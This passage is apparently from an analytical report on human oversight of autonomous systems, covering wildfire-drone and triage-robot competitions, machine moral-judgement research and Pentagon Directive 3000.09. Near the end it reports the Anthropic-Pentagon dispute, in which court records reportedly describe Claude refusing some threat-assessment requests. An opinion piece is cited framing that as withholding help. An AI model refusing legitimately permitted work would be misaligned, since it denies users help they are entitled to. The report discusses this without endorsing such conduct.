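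Some of the difficulties were more mundane. Dryad had to postpone its test because equipment arrived late.

### Permission to fly

The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American airspace, did not approve Wildfire Quest's original suppressant capsule, a problem that faster software could not have solved. The students improvised with vacuum-sealed bags of water that fell through a trapdoor.

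Regulators have reason to be careful, because a firefighting drone flies far out of sight, drops a heavy load, possibly near people, and may share the sky with crewed aircraft heading to the same fire. American rules have traditionally required a commercial drone's pilot to keep it in sight unless the FAA grants an exception. A town in California would have neither of the advantages the teams had in Alaska, where a specialist university centre managed the airspace and XPRIZE chose the site partly because so few people live there.

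A fire service can't obtain an approval like this within ten minutes, so it would need one before the season starts, with agreed routes, heights and loads, and a way to clear the drones out when a crewed aircraft arrives. This is another case of pre-delegation, and both regulators and the fire chief would have to accept it.

XPRIZE anticipated the problem. While designing the competition, it suggested inviting decision-makers to watch a safety demonstration, and it held one in Alaska after the tests. Lori Moore-Merrell, a former head of the US Fire Administration, told the guests that policy and operating standards had to change along with the technology. Dryad plans drone trials in 2027 and sales in 2028, which seems optimistic unless regulators move quickly.

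### Would a human check have taken too long?

A human check would have broken the competition's rules but added little time. At 72 km/h, a drone that waits 15 seconds for approval loses 300 metres of range. In the earlier example, the team would need twelve launch sites instead of eleven.

Even this loss is avoidable. The drone can take off while the person looks at the picture, because a launch, unlike a dropped load, is easy to reverse. Dryad and AURA already sent a smaller drone ahead to inspect the fire, and its picture could have gone to a fire officer while the suppression drone was on its way.

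The person would need to be awake and have a working link. Requests could also pile up, as they would with the Pentagon's swarms. If lightning started 20 fires in the same minute and each check took 15 seconds, the last request would wait almost five minutes, so a dispatch centre would need a second or third reviewer.

Camera networks already work in a similar way. ALERTCalifornia has more than 1,000 cameras. Software marks possible smoke, and staff at the state fire agency check the image before they send a crew. In the first two months of a 2023 trial, the software identified 77 fires before anyone called the emergency number. This is an early figure, and we can't judge the software's accuracy without the number of missed fires and false alarms. But checking the images is manageable. If every camera raised one false alarm a day, 1,000 checks of 15 seconds each would take one person about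 four hours.

These networks do less than XPRIZE asked for, since a crew still has to drive to the fire, but they show that human confirmation can fit into a fast response. A person might even have helped in Alaska, because when a tower and an aircraft disagree about smoke, someone who has seen a lot of it may be able to tell in seconds which is right. XPRIZE's rules gave the teams no reason to try this. A second category with one human reviewer per team would have shown whether the check slowed the response and how many mistakes it prevented.

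### A defence company at a firefighting contest

Anduril built its competition system on technology it already had. The British military had already hired it to protect bases with Lattice, Sentry towers and an earlier version of its Ghost drones, according to Janes, a defence publisher. In November 2025 the US Army chose Lattice as its fire control platform against drones, according to *Anduril’s Lattice chosen as US Army’s counter‑UAS fire control platform* (Singsit, 2025). "Fire control" here means directing weapons.

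In both jobs, software has to notice something small in a large area, compare several sensors, decide whether the object matters and send a machine to it. A better method for reconciling data from a tower and an aircraft could help both a fire service and an army. But recognising smoke is a separate skill, and the two missed fires suggest that experience with intruders and drones doesn't provide it. An enemy can also jam radios and put out decoys, which a fire can't, so success in Alaska would be weak evidence of how Lattice performs in combat.

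Anduril is very unlikely to have entered for the money. Fortune (2026) reports that the company's latest Army contract is worth up to $20 billion over ten years. At that maximum, the contract would bring in as much as Anduril's $2.2 million from XPRIZE about every ten hours.

XPRIZE's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that teams keep the rights to what they develop for the competition. Anduril may use what it learned in Alaska in its military products, and AURA's university partners may publish or license their work, but none of them has to share it. There is no public evidence that Anduril has yet used anything from the competition in its military products. Its entry shows military software moving into civilian research, which is a little different from the usual worry that civilian research will end up in weapons.

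## Triage robots and research on machine moral judgement

Someone bleeding heavily can die within minutes, and after a large accident two medics may face fifty casualties. The medics must *triage* them, or sort them by urgency, because they can't treat everyone at once. From 2023 to 2026 DARPA ran the Triage Challenge, a competition for drones and ground robots that find injured people and assess them from a distance. These robots only advise the medics. The US military has also funded research on machines that would make hard choices themselves, including whom to treat first and when not to shoot.

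### Too few medics

Under DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026), the rulebook for the final, a casualty with severe bleeding needs help within 5 minutes and one who is struggling to breathe needs it within 10. Casualties classed as non-urgent should survive for at least 25 minutes.

Suppose two medics reach a scene with 54 casualties, the number in one scenario at the final, and need 45 seconds (an invented figure) to reach and assess each person. After five minutes they have seen 12 people, and they need about 20 minutes to see everyone. Nine medics could do it within five minutes. Each assessment is quick, so the delay comes from the shortage of medics. Kimberly Elenberg of Carnegie Mellon University, whose team builds triage robots, gives the same reason in eWeek's *Inside DARPA’s High-Stakes Challenge to Build Life-Saving Robots*: "We simply do not have enough responders for mass-casualty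 incidents."

Robots can speed up triage but cannot stop bleeding. If treating one person takes two minutes, two medics can treat only four people in the first five minutes, however good their map is, though the map helps them pick the right four. DARPA has since opened a contest focused on treatment, *Surgical*, which offers $3.5 million in prizes for robots that assist with trauma surgery and eventually perform it alone. The stated reason is again a shortage of people, this time surgeons.

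Another reason to use triage robots is to keep medics from becoming casualties themselves. Tucker (2026), writing for the University of Maryland, reports that the Air Force Research Laboratory was in contract talks about a similar system, in which robots would go in before medics where airmen may have been exposed to toxic chemicals.

### Measuring a pulse from two metres away

The robots may not touch anyone. Ground robots have to stay at least 2 metres from people, and drones between 1 and 10 metres, depending on their weight. Teams usually use drones to find people from above, then send ground robots closer to measure vital signs and look for injuries, as Penn Engineering's *Autonomous Search-and-Triage Robots for the DARPA Triage Challenge* describes.

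Infobae, an Argentine news site drawing on an Ars Technica report, explains how the winning team, RoboScout from the University of Maryland, measures a pulse. A four-legged robot points a camera on its arm at the person's forehead and cheeks. Each heartbeat slightly changes the skin's colour, and software measures how often this change repeats. A change that repeats 1.5 times a second means a pulse of 90 beats a minute. In 12 seconds, a heart at 95 beats a minute beats only once more than a heart at 90, so the camera needs roughly 12 seconds of steady video to tell them apart. A 3D camera measures breathing from the movement of the chest.

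RoboScout trained its software to recognise bleeding and other wounds using more than 4,000 colour images and 1,000 thermal and 3D images. The robots also talk to people to test whether they are alert. In a rehearsal that Tucker watched, one robot asked a victim to move her arms, took pictures and told her a medic would come soon.

The results go into a *casualty report*, which the team's base station sends to DARPA's scoring computer. Depending on the test, it can include the person's position and floor, injuries, alertness, pulse and breathing rate. A report without a photograph earns no points. In the first quick pass, the software puts each person into one of five categories:

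| Category | Meaning in the rules |
|---|---|
| Urgent, bleeding | Needs help within 5 minutes |
| Urgent, airway | Needs help within 10 minutes |
| Non-urgent, can walk | No apparent life-threatening injury |
| Non-urgent, cannot walk | No apparent life-threatening injury |
| Deceased | No visible breathing and no response |

A second scale, from 1 to 4, sets the order of evacuation. Living people who don't respond at all go first, and those who can walk go last, together with the dead.

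These definitions contain most of the moral judgement. Medical experts and DARPA decided beforehand that an unresponsive casualty should be evacuated before one who can talk and has a broken leg, so the software only has to classify each casualty. The organisers can check its answers because they know what condition each actor is simulating.

### How minutes became points

In 2025, teams earned extra points for finding a casualty early, according to DARPA's *Systems Competition*, its page on that year's event.

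| Time of the report | Extra points |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes after the start | 3 |
| 5 to 10 minutes | 2 |
| 10 to 15 minutes | 1 |
| After 15 minutes | 0 |

A complete and correct report earned 25 points before any bonus. Teams could earn five more for recognising the most dangerous problems within an early "golden window". A team that first reached someone after 16 minutes could therefore still earn 25 points, even though a person with severe bleeding would have died well before then.

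The 2025 scoring also made guessing worthwhile. A correct answer on whether someone was bleeding severely earned four points, and a wrong one lost two. A robot that guessed yes or no at random would have gained one point per casualty on average.

DARPA changed both of these things for the 2026 final. Its first test was a 15-minute search, in which the value of each find shrank steadily:

value of a find = time remaining ÷ length of the run

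Teams earned 80 percent of the full value for a casualty found after 3 minutes and 20 percent for one found after 12 minutes. For a false alarm, they lost half of what a real find at the same moment would have earned, and they could not withdraw a report. For example, the software might detect a possible person after five minutes, when another minute of observation would show whether it is one. Reporting at once is then the better choice only if the software's estimated probability that the shape is a person is at least 83 percent.

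The second test lasted five minutes and covered the first quick sorting of casualties, so every 30 seconds of delay removed a tenth of a casualty's point value. A blind guess among the five categories now lost points on average. The third test covered detailed injuries and evacuation order, and gave no points for speed.

The rules forbade team members to confirm or reject the software's categories, or even to mark part of a picture for it to look at. In DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, by contrast, a supervisor looked at the pictures before reporting a find. At 15 seconds per casualty, one person would have needed the full five minutes of the sorting test to check all 20 casualties, but three people could have done it in under two. The ban makes sense in a contest between algorithms, but a fire service cannot learn from the results whether a paramedic at a screen would have caught the software's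 mistakes.

### Fifteen points for autonomy

The top prize depended on runs in which real medics worked with the robots. These runs had their own scoring, with a bonus on top of the usual 100 points.

| What earned points | Maximum |
|---|---|
| Treating severely injured people before they "died" | 20 |
| Finding people quickly | 25 |
| Sorting them quickly and correctly | 25 |
| Getting the order of evacuation right | 15 |
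| Choosing the right people for the first vehicles | 15 |
| Bonus for at least 60 percent autonomy | 15 |

The bonus was all or nothing and worth 15 points, as much as a team could gain by raising the share of dying casualties that its medics treated from 25 to 100 percent. In a scenario with 20 such casualties, each one treated added one point. An operator who had used up the permitted manual time would therefore have lowered the team's score by manually flying a drone into a cellar to save two more people, even with some credit for finding and sorting them.

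The bonus covered only driving and flying, since the sorting had to be fully automatic anyway. DARPA counted time as manual control whenever an operator came within four feet of the base station or touched the table with the controllers, with a minimum of one second each time. It seems to have counted the team as a whole, so if an operator took over one robot while nine others carried on alone, the whole team would count as being in manual control. The figure therefore reflects how often somebody had to step in, and it can greatly overstate how much of the robots' movement people directed.

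A year earlier, DARPA had required full autonomy. It may have relaxed the rule because the courses were harder or because it wanted to see what medics and machines could do together. Either way, 60 percent is a modest threshold after three years of a programme for which DARPA requested systems that work "without the need for substantive human interventions".

### The final at Disaster City

DARPA held the first two events in Georgia. DART, a team from the research organisation Battelle, scored highest at both. In 2024 it got 92.5 points and the runner-up, Coordinated Robotics, got 84, according to DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events*. DART could not take the $120,000 prize because DARPA was already paying for its work, so the money went to Coordinated Robotics (DARPA, 2024). In 2025, on courses that imitated a plane crash and a night ambush, DART scored 728, RoboScout scored 630, and one of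 the nine teams scored zero.

The final took place from 5 to 13 November 2026 at Disaster City, a training site near College Station in Texas. About 500 volunteers played the injured, with simulated wounds and artificial blood. The organisers heated the blood so that thermal cameras would record it cooling on the ground as real blood does.

RoboScout won the $1.5 million grand prize, and DART came second with $500,000. DART had relied entirely on drones in its earlier wins. RoboScout combined drones with three robot dogs, which could search buildings, cellars and the space around vehicles. RoboScout also won $12,500 for measuring vital signs most accurately, as Herschbach (2026) reports for the university.

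UA.News' *У США університетська команда виграла $1,5 млн у конкурсі оборонного агентства*, a second account based on Ars Technica, describes the semifinal. Each team worked with two medics in two 25-minute scenarios, a daytime tornado at an open-air market and a night attack on a military base. RoboScout and its medics found every casualty, while medics working without robots found about half. The team also identified three people who had seemed stable but were getting worse from internal bleeding.

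Finding everyone instead of half is a big difference, and the organisers deserve credit for including a comparison, since most robot competitions don't. But the rules let the robots begin searching ten minutes before the medics were allowed in. That advantage could carry over to a real disaster if the drones are stationed nearby and the ambulance is still on the road, but not if the drones arrive in the same ambulance. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the medics without robots got extra time, or what they would have found with one ordinary camera drone and a pilot. The accounts also give no figure for how many casualties each group treated in time, which is a better measure than the number found.

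Stephen Winchell, DARPA's director, said afterwards that the agency had "decisively proven" that teams combining people and machines are superior. A comparison with one baseline in a few staged scenarios can't prove that, though it makes the idea look promising.

RoboScout's operators used manual control for nearly 40 percent of each run, or almost ten minutes of a 25-minute run, which was just inside the limit for the bonus. Because they came so close to the limit every time, they probably planned for it and took over whenever it helped, for as long as the bonus allowed. A different threshold might have produced a different figure, so 40 percent is a poor estimate of how much help the robots needed, but it does show that the best team in the competition still found it worthwhile to steer by hand.

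### Actors and patients

Jeremy Pamplin, the retired Army doctor who managed the programme, said the teams trained their models mostly on simulated injuries, so they still have to test them on data from real trauma patients. RoboScout uses statistics from real cases in its software for evacuation priorities, but its cameras have mostly filmed healthy people made up to look injured.

DARPA checked the pulse readings against the actual heart rates of volunteers with healthy hearts. The changes in skin colour used to measure pulse are faintest in the people who need help most, because someone who has lost a lot of blood has less of it flowing through the skin. The changes are also harder to detect in darker skin, where pigment absorbs more of the light. A wrong reading would not have changed anyone's priority in the competition, because DARPA's categories do not use heart rate. Doctors who later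 add heart rate to the software would first have to check how accurate the readings are for these patients.

Joshua Gaus, an engineer on the winning team, says in the Maryland Robotics Center's *Robot-Assisted Triage* that people recognise unusual cases, but robots miss whatever was absent from their training data.

Some mistakes are much worse than others. If a camera fails to see shallow breathing under a winter coat and the person doesn't answer, the software marks them as deceased. Medics running between urgent cases may then never check on them. The sorting test penalised this error as much as mistaking a person who could walk for one who could not. A hospital would presumably want a far heavier penalty, even if that meant some wasted trips to people who really are dead.

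In Tucker's account of the rehearsal, robots spent ten minutes gathering information at a mock pile-up with two dozen victims. Coloured pins appeared on the tablets of two medics waiting at the edge. Red meant high need, yellow lower need and black dead. The medics took a few seconds to divide the patients between them. One told the other, "You go to 22, I'll go to 1," and they ran.

### The ethical governor

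When one medic has two casualties who both need urgent treatment, one of them has to wait. Researchers have worked for about twenty years on machines that would make moral decisions like this, starting with weapons.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, proposed an *ethical governor* for armed robots in 2007, with money from the US Army. He named it after the governor on a steam engine, a device that stops the engine from running too fast. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that carries it out, and it works in three steps:

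1. It checks whether the robot's orders require it to attack this kind of target.
2. It checks the attack against a list of prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. A single violation blocks the shot.
3. If the attack passes, it looks for the weapon and firing position that would harm the fewest civilians. If the expected harm is still too great for the target's military value, it blocks the shot after all.

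In a simulation, a drone came across enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor kept it from firing. Arkin based the scenario on a real case in Afghanistan in 2006. He also designed a crude form of guilt, a number that rises when an attack does more damage than expected. When the number gets high enough, the robot loses the use of its weapons for the rest of the mission.

Arkin argues that such robots might eventually behave better than soldiers do, because they don't get angry and don't have to protect themselves. In a 2006 Army survey, fewer than half of the soldiers and Marines in Iraq agreed that they should treat all civilians with dignity and respect. A robot that can risk being shot at can also wait until it has confirmed that the other person is armed. This is nearly the opposite of the usual military argument, because the robot gives people on the ground more time rather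 than less.

Critics such as Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, reply that Arkin's governor relies on targets having been identified correctly, which is the hardest part. It can spare a cemetery only if the place has already been identified as one. The database labelled the school at Minab as a military building, so a governor would have had no grounds to block that strike. Arkin himself leaves target recognition for others to solve.

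The governor is also of little use in triage. It removes forbidden options, but a medic with two badly injured patients is allowed to treat either one first.

### The Navy's robot medic

In 2014 the US Office of Naval Research gave $7.5 million over five years to Tufts, Brown, Yale, Georgetown and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute for research on moral reasoning in robots. Tufts illustrated the project with a triage problem. A robot has orders to carry urgently needed medicine to a field hospital, and on the way it meets a Marine with a broken thigh bone. The robot must decide whether to stop and, if it does, whether it is permissible to hurt him badly by pulling on the leg, which may be necessary to prevent fatal bleeding.

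Selmer Bringsjord's group at Rensselaer wanted to handle the shortage of time in two stages. Every decision would go through a very fast ethical check, and only those that looked problematic would set off slower reasoning in formal logic. This is a sensible division of labour, but if the fast check misses a problematic case, the slower reasoning never starts.

Other researchers in the project studied what people expect of robots. In *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) told participants about a runaway train in a mine with four miners on board. Depending on the version, a repairman or a repair robot could divert the train onto a side track, where it would kill one person instead. Participants expected the robot, more than the man, to divert the train, and they blamed the robot more than the man for not doing so.

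The answers concern an imaginary train, and people may feel differently about a real machine that has just killed someone. But if the difference also appears in real cases, a robot that perfectly imitates a good human decision-maker would still do something many people consider wrong for a robot. That would be a problem for the next programme, which is based on imitating human decision-makers.

### In the Moment

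In 2022, DARPA announced In the Moment, a program on difficult decisions. DARPA defines these as decisions where trusted experts disagree and there is no right answer to check against. The first phase covered small military units with several wounded and little equipment, and the second covered mass-casualty events.

Take a car crash with two people trapped, both in serious danger. One is the drunk driver who caused it. The other is a passenger whose injuries are slightly less severe. Some medics would go strictly by the injuries and some would help the passenger first. A programmer who wants to train software on the correct answer has none to give it. In the Moment therefore tries to reproduce the judgement of a particular person:

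1. Researchers put experienced people through scenarios and score them on attributes that influence their choices, such as their willingness to take risks.
2. An algorithm receives one person's scores and tries to decide as that person would.
3. This algorithm, an ordinary one without the scores and a human professional all face new scenarios.
4. Other triage professionals see the decisions without knowing who or what made them, and say which decision-maker they would delegate to.

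Several teams have published algorithms for the second step. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, wrote 62 triage scenarios around six attributes: fairness, risk aversion, attachment to protocol, a preference for staying with the current patient, concern for the greatest total benefit, and *moral desert*, the idea that people's actions affect what they deserve. They described an attribute to a language model, asked it to decide with a high or low level of that attribute, and checked whether its choices matched.

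The models could be steered this way without retraining. Results improved when the researchers asked the same question several times, sometimes with the opposite instruction, and counted each answer given under the opposite instruction as a vote against that answer. In the car crash, a model with a high setting for moral desert would pick the passenger, but if it also picked the passenger with the low setting, that would count against the choice.

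The study shows that the method works, but it used open models from 2023, which today's models far surpass, so it gives little indication of how well the method works now. It also had only about ten scenarios for each attribute (62 across six), so one changed answer can move a score by ten percentage points. A second group's paper, *Aligning to Human Decision-Makers in Military Medical Triage* (Molineaux and colleagues, 2024), used stored examples of earlier decisions instead of a language model's general knowledge. This makes it easier to see where a choice came from, but someone has to collect enough examples first.

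### Would a medic delegate?

Both papers are mainly about whether an algorithm can match a set of attributes. There is much less public information on the separate question of whether anyone would hand the decision over to an algorithm.

Hiding whether a human or an algorithm made each decision stops the professionals from favouring the human out of habit, but it also removes information they may care about. *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray, 2018) reports nine studies in which participants disliked machines making such decisions in medicine, law, driving and war, even when the outcome was good. They objected less when the machine only gave advice. These participants were ordinary members of the public, and a medic with thirty patients may object less than they did. Still, a medic who prefers the algorithm's answers in a blind test might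 refuse to delegate after learning that an algorithm produced them. A useful study would ask the same people whether they would delegate, both before and after telling them which answers came from the algorithm.

The answers may also depend on who would otherwise decide. Delegating to an algorithm is strange when a surgeon is present, but much less so when the only alternative is a frightened nineteen-year-old with two days of first-aid training. The choice DARPA offers its professionals may not capture this difference.

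Speed is a weak argument for delegating this choice to a machine. Once the two medics at the rehearsal had the information, they divided up their patients in one sentence. A machine's choice would save time mainly when one medic has far more casualties than anyone can keep in mind, or when no medic has arrived and a robot has a single tourniquet to deliver. In the second case, a remote medic could still choose if the communications link works.

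### ASIMOV

DARPA's newest programme in this area, ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values), aims to produce two-part benchmarks that measure the ethical difficulty of a situation and an autonomous system's readiness to deal with it. The programme leaves the choice of values to others. Its name also recalls Isaac Asimov, the novelist who invented the three laws of robotics. DARPA says the programme does not build weapons or algorithms for them.

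A supply robot on an empty road would score low on difficulty, while an armed robot in a market, with children nearby and vague orders from a tired commander, would score high. A commander could then refuse to send a robot into situations above its tested level.

In December 2024 DARPA named seven contractors for ASIMOV, including Lockheed Martin, RTX, the University of New South Wales and Kitware, a software company that also works on In the Moment. Another, CoVar, wants to represent a scenario and the commander's intentions as a network of linked facts and calculate a difficulty score from it. No ASIMOV benchmark seems to have become part of the Pentagon's approval process yet. Even a good benchmark would need people to apply it, and the Pentagon's weapons-testing office has lost most of its staff.

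A single number could also hide the source of the disagreement it is supposed to measure. Two situations might both score 70, but a better camera would help only in the one where the facts are unclear, not in the one where the facts are clear and the values conflict.

### Whose judgement, and who answers for it

Matt Turek, who ran In the Moment at its launch, used an example from medical imaging to respond to the objection that triage dilemmas have no right answer. Radiologists often disagree about where a tumour ends, but researchers can still test software by comparing its outlines with the range of outlines experts draw. If the software's outlines usually fall within that range, it does about as well as the experts.

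The comparison works for disagreements about facts. A tumour has an edge, even if no one can see it clearly, and the experts' outlines probably cluster around it. No comparable fact settles whether a medic should treat the drunk driver first. If experts are split evenly, both choices fall within the range, so the software passes whichever it picks. The test is useful for catching a machine that does something no expert would do, but it can't show which of the remaining choices is better.

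A second problem with matching algorithms to individual doctors is that similar patients could be treated differently. If the Army ran two identical aid stations a kilometre apart, one with an algorithm set to a cautious doctor's scores and the other to a bold doctor's, a patient with the same wound might get surgery at one and wait at the other. An algorithm matched to an admired doctor could also copy that doctor's prejudices. Sally Applin, an anthropologist who studies AI, warned in the Washington Post in 2022 that such software could carry bias into triage.

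Turek argues for matching over fixed values, which he says would not suit the military because a commander's intentions change from one situation to the next. A defender could add that patients already depend on which doctor happens to be on duty, and that nobody can look up a doctor's attitude to risk, whereas a hospital could inspect an algorithm's settings in advance and rule some of them out. This is a real advantage, but only for the attributes the researchers chose to measure. None of Hu and colleagues' six attributes would show that someone takes women's pain less seriously than men's, and a language model may have learned that tendency from its training text without anyone setting it.

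In the same newspaper article, Peter Asaro, a philosopher at the New School in New York, raised harder cases, such as whether civilians have to wait when an explosion injures both them and soldiers. He said people can tell a machine which group to put first, but the machine will not work that out for them. DARPA would probably agree, since In the Moment takes its values from people. The disagreement is about whether scores measured in calm conditions are enough to settle what to do after an explosion.

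If a patient dies because a triage robot prioritised someone else, there may be nobody whom it would be fair to hold responsible. The doctor whose scores the robot used may never have heard of the patient, the programmer didn't choose the scores, and the medic only switched the robot on. Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, made the same argument about fully autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Arkin's reply was a control system that, before a mission, would show the operator what the robot is allowed to do and require the operator to accept responsibility for it by name. The operator would have to accept responsibility again for every override.

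For triage, that would at least record who delegated what. Blaming the person who delegated is fair if the danger was foreseeable, for example because the software had never been used on real patients. It is much less fair if that person was a medic who had ten seconds to accept the terms while people were screaming.

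## Rules on human judgement: Directive 3000.09 and the Geneva talks

Neither US policy nor any treaty sets a minimum time for a person to decide on an attack. The main American rule, Pentagon Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and leaves officials to work out what is appropriate for each weapon. In Geneva, governments have discussed international rules for more than ten years, and in November 2026 they agreed to continue for another two. Under most versions of these rules, a person can decide before the attack by setting limits the weapon must keep to.

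### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012. The revised version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), treats a weapon as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. This includes weapons that an operator can override, such as a Phalanx gun in automatic mode.

A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The operator can select a particular formation of enemy tanks, but choosing a model of tank doesn't count as selecting a target. A Ukrainian drone that steers itself into the truck its pilot marked would be semi-autonomous under these rules, while a drone set to attack any truck of a certain model would be autonomous.

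The directive doesn't require a human in the loop, though people often assume it does, and it doesn't ban autonomous weapons. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made both points before the 2023 revision. Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an article on a West Point law site, similarly overstates the directive's requirements, claiming that commanders must always be able to override the system. The directive does require clear procedures for switching functions off, but it treats weapons with a working override as only one kind of autonomous weapon. A drone that has lost its radio link can still comply if it breaks off an attack that it can't complete within the time and area its commander intended.

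### The exemption for urgent defence

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the forces can use it. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, as well as non-lethal devices that work without physical force, such as jammers, if they target only equipment. It also exempts supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles and bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks".

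The weapon must therefore meet other conditions besides a shortage of time: it must defend something nearby, aim at equipment and have an operator who can stop it. These conditions resemble the ones that make missile defence a special case.

The 2023 revision also exempted supervised weapons that defend drones and robot boats. This exemption applies even when an attack is not time-critical, although losing an empty boat matters much less than losing a crew. A supervisor also needs a working link to stop the weapon, and robot boats often operate where links are poor.

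"Equipment" is also a broad category, because it includes crewed aircraft. The exemption would cover Patriot's automatic mode, which shot down an F/A-18 in 2003. Exempt weapons must still pass tests and a legal review, but they skip the review in which the three officials could ask how the computer distinguishes a friendly jet from a missile.

### An imaginary drone goes through the review

Imagine a drone that hunts mobile rocket launchers. An officer gives it a square 10 km on each side and two hours, and it attacks any launcher of one model without asking. Its maker argues that a launcher can fire and drive away before a person has looked at the picture. The review would go roughly like this:

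1. **Is it semi-autonomous?** No. The officer chose a model of launcher, not particular launchers.
2. **Is it an exempt defence?** No. An enemy launcher may be about to fire at a base, but the drone goes looking for it instead of intercepting the rocket.
3. **Approval for development.** The under secretaries for policy and for research, with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, examine the design. They have to verify that the drone can keep to its square and its two hours. If it can't, it must ask the operator or stop. Since it may have no link, it needs a way to give up, such as flying home. They also look at the danger to anything that is not a target, the test plans and a preliminary legal review.
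4. **Approval for use.** The under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. The officials now need test results from realistic conditions, including enemy tricks, as well as trained operators and a finished legal review. The maker must also have shown that engineers can reprogram the drone quickly if it misbehaves.

The directive sets no maximum error rate for these officials to apply. Suppose the drone recognises 95 percent of launchers and mistakes one lorry in a thousand for a launcher. In a desert square with 4 launchers and 100 lorries, it attacks 3.8 launchers and 0.1 lorries on average. In a square with 4 launchers and a motorway carrying 2,000 lorries, it also attacks two lorries on average, about a third of its attacks. The officials could reasonably approve it for the desert alone. Using it in a substantially different environment would then require a new review.

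The maker could also avoid the senior review by giving the drone no automatic mode and having it send the operator a picture of each launcher and wait for a click. The drone would then be semi-autonomous, however briefly the operator looks. In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy defence secretary can waive the review.

There is little public evidence of how the review works in practice. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 congressional report, which said no weapon was known to have gone through the review, and a Pentagon official who declined in January 2023 to comment on individual weapons. The Pentagon was still saying little in June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Congress should know more than the public, since laws passed in 2023 and 2024 require the Pentagon to notify lawmakers of changes to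 the directive and report to them each year on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves.

### Pressure to move faster in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a new review every year. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI but also for testing and "controllability", the ability to monitor a system and correct it. It keeps commanders accountable but does not set a level of human judgement. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden administration's policies, told Breaking Defense that he saw "a lot more continuity here than change."

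Senator Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, asked the Pentagon how it would balance speed against the risk of manipulation by adversaries who want to cause friendly fire or civilian deaths. He also asked whether adversaries might use such incidents to make the United States lose access to allied territory. For example, an enemy could put a decoy launcher beside a school in an allied country. If a drone attacked the decoy, the ally might close its bases to American forces.

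The Pentagon had already changed its targeting doctrine in April. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes a new chapter on the future, according to which the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems." A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. These statements can both be true, since the chapter is about the future and the official was describing the present. But the official's assurance is stricter than the directive, and it is hard to reconcile with a Phalanx in automatic mode unless the official did not count Phalanx as AI.

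Under a memo that defence secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September, lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of receiving the necessary information (ExecutiveGov, *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*). Commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. There is a good case for this, because enemy drones change quickly and a jammer approved after a year may no longer work. Ten days is enough to read a file but not to arrange a missing test, so it matters who decides that the file is complete and the 10 days can start.

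### Does command software count as a weapon?

CSIS wants the revised directive to cover the software that commands weapons as well as the weapons themselves. It would define an autonomous weapon system as any agent, whether in a munition or in command software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Its paper argues that people who apply the current definition tend to look for a drone or a missile, but the choice of target is moving to the software that combines sensor data and assigns the drones.

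For example, suppose a base has fifty drones that can only fly to coordinates they receive and attack there. A program at headquarters searches radar and camera data, chooses the coordinates and sends them to the drones. Together, the drones and the program attack targets that no person chose. Someone who reviewed them separately could miss this, because each drone only attacks the point it is given and the program carries no explosives.

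A careful lawyer could argue that the directive already covers a drone that gets its targets from a program, because it defines an operator as a person and no person is selecting the targets. But the directive applies only to weapon systems, and an office in a hurry could use that limit to keep its software out of the review. The CSIS definition would make it harder to exclude the software this way.

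One sentence in the paper would apply the directive much more broadly, to any agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That would probably include Maven, the software the military used to prepare targets in Iran, even though people approve its targets. Maven would still be semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review, but it would have to meet the directive's standards for testing and clear displays. The paper's narrower definition would leave Maven outside the directive. The paper should have chosen between the two definitions, because the software involved at Minab had a person approving its targets.

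Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions but keeping their basic structure. CSIS wants the military to adopt autonomous command software quickly and isn't mainly asking for caution. It hardly discusses how much delay the wider definition might cause.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Limits on a weapon can also come from the company that supplies the software. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reports that, during negotiations over a $200 million contract, Anthropic wanted to keep barring the military from using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded the freedom to use Claude for "any lawful purpose", according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*.

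Anthropic says it imposed the weapons restriction because today's models are not reliable enough to select and engage targets without a person. Better models could in principle remove this objection. The Pentagon replied that a private company should not constrain military action, and that restrictions built into Claude might disable a system during an operation. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion article, notes that the court record describes Claude refusing some requests about threat assessments and intercepted messages. A refusal leaves an officer who has only a few minutes to act without the requested help, much as a lost radio link would.

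The restriction was stricter than Pentagon policy, since the directive permits fully autonomous weapons after a review. But the Pentagon says it does not do what the restriction forbade. The two sides mainly disagreed about who would decide whether that changed.

Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which shut it out of military contracts, and the company sued. The courts have since reached opposite results under different laws:

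- In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled one designation "illegal and baseless", according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026). The law in that case is aimed at adversaries who might sabotage military systems.
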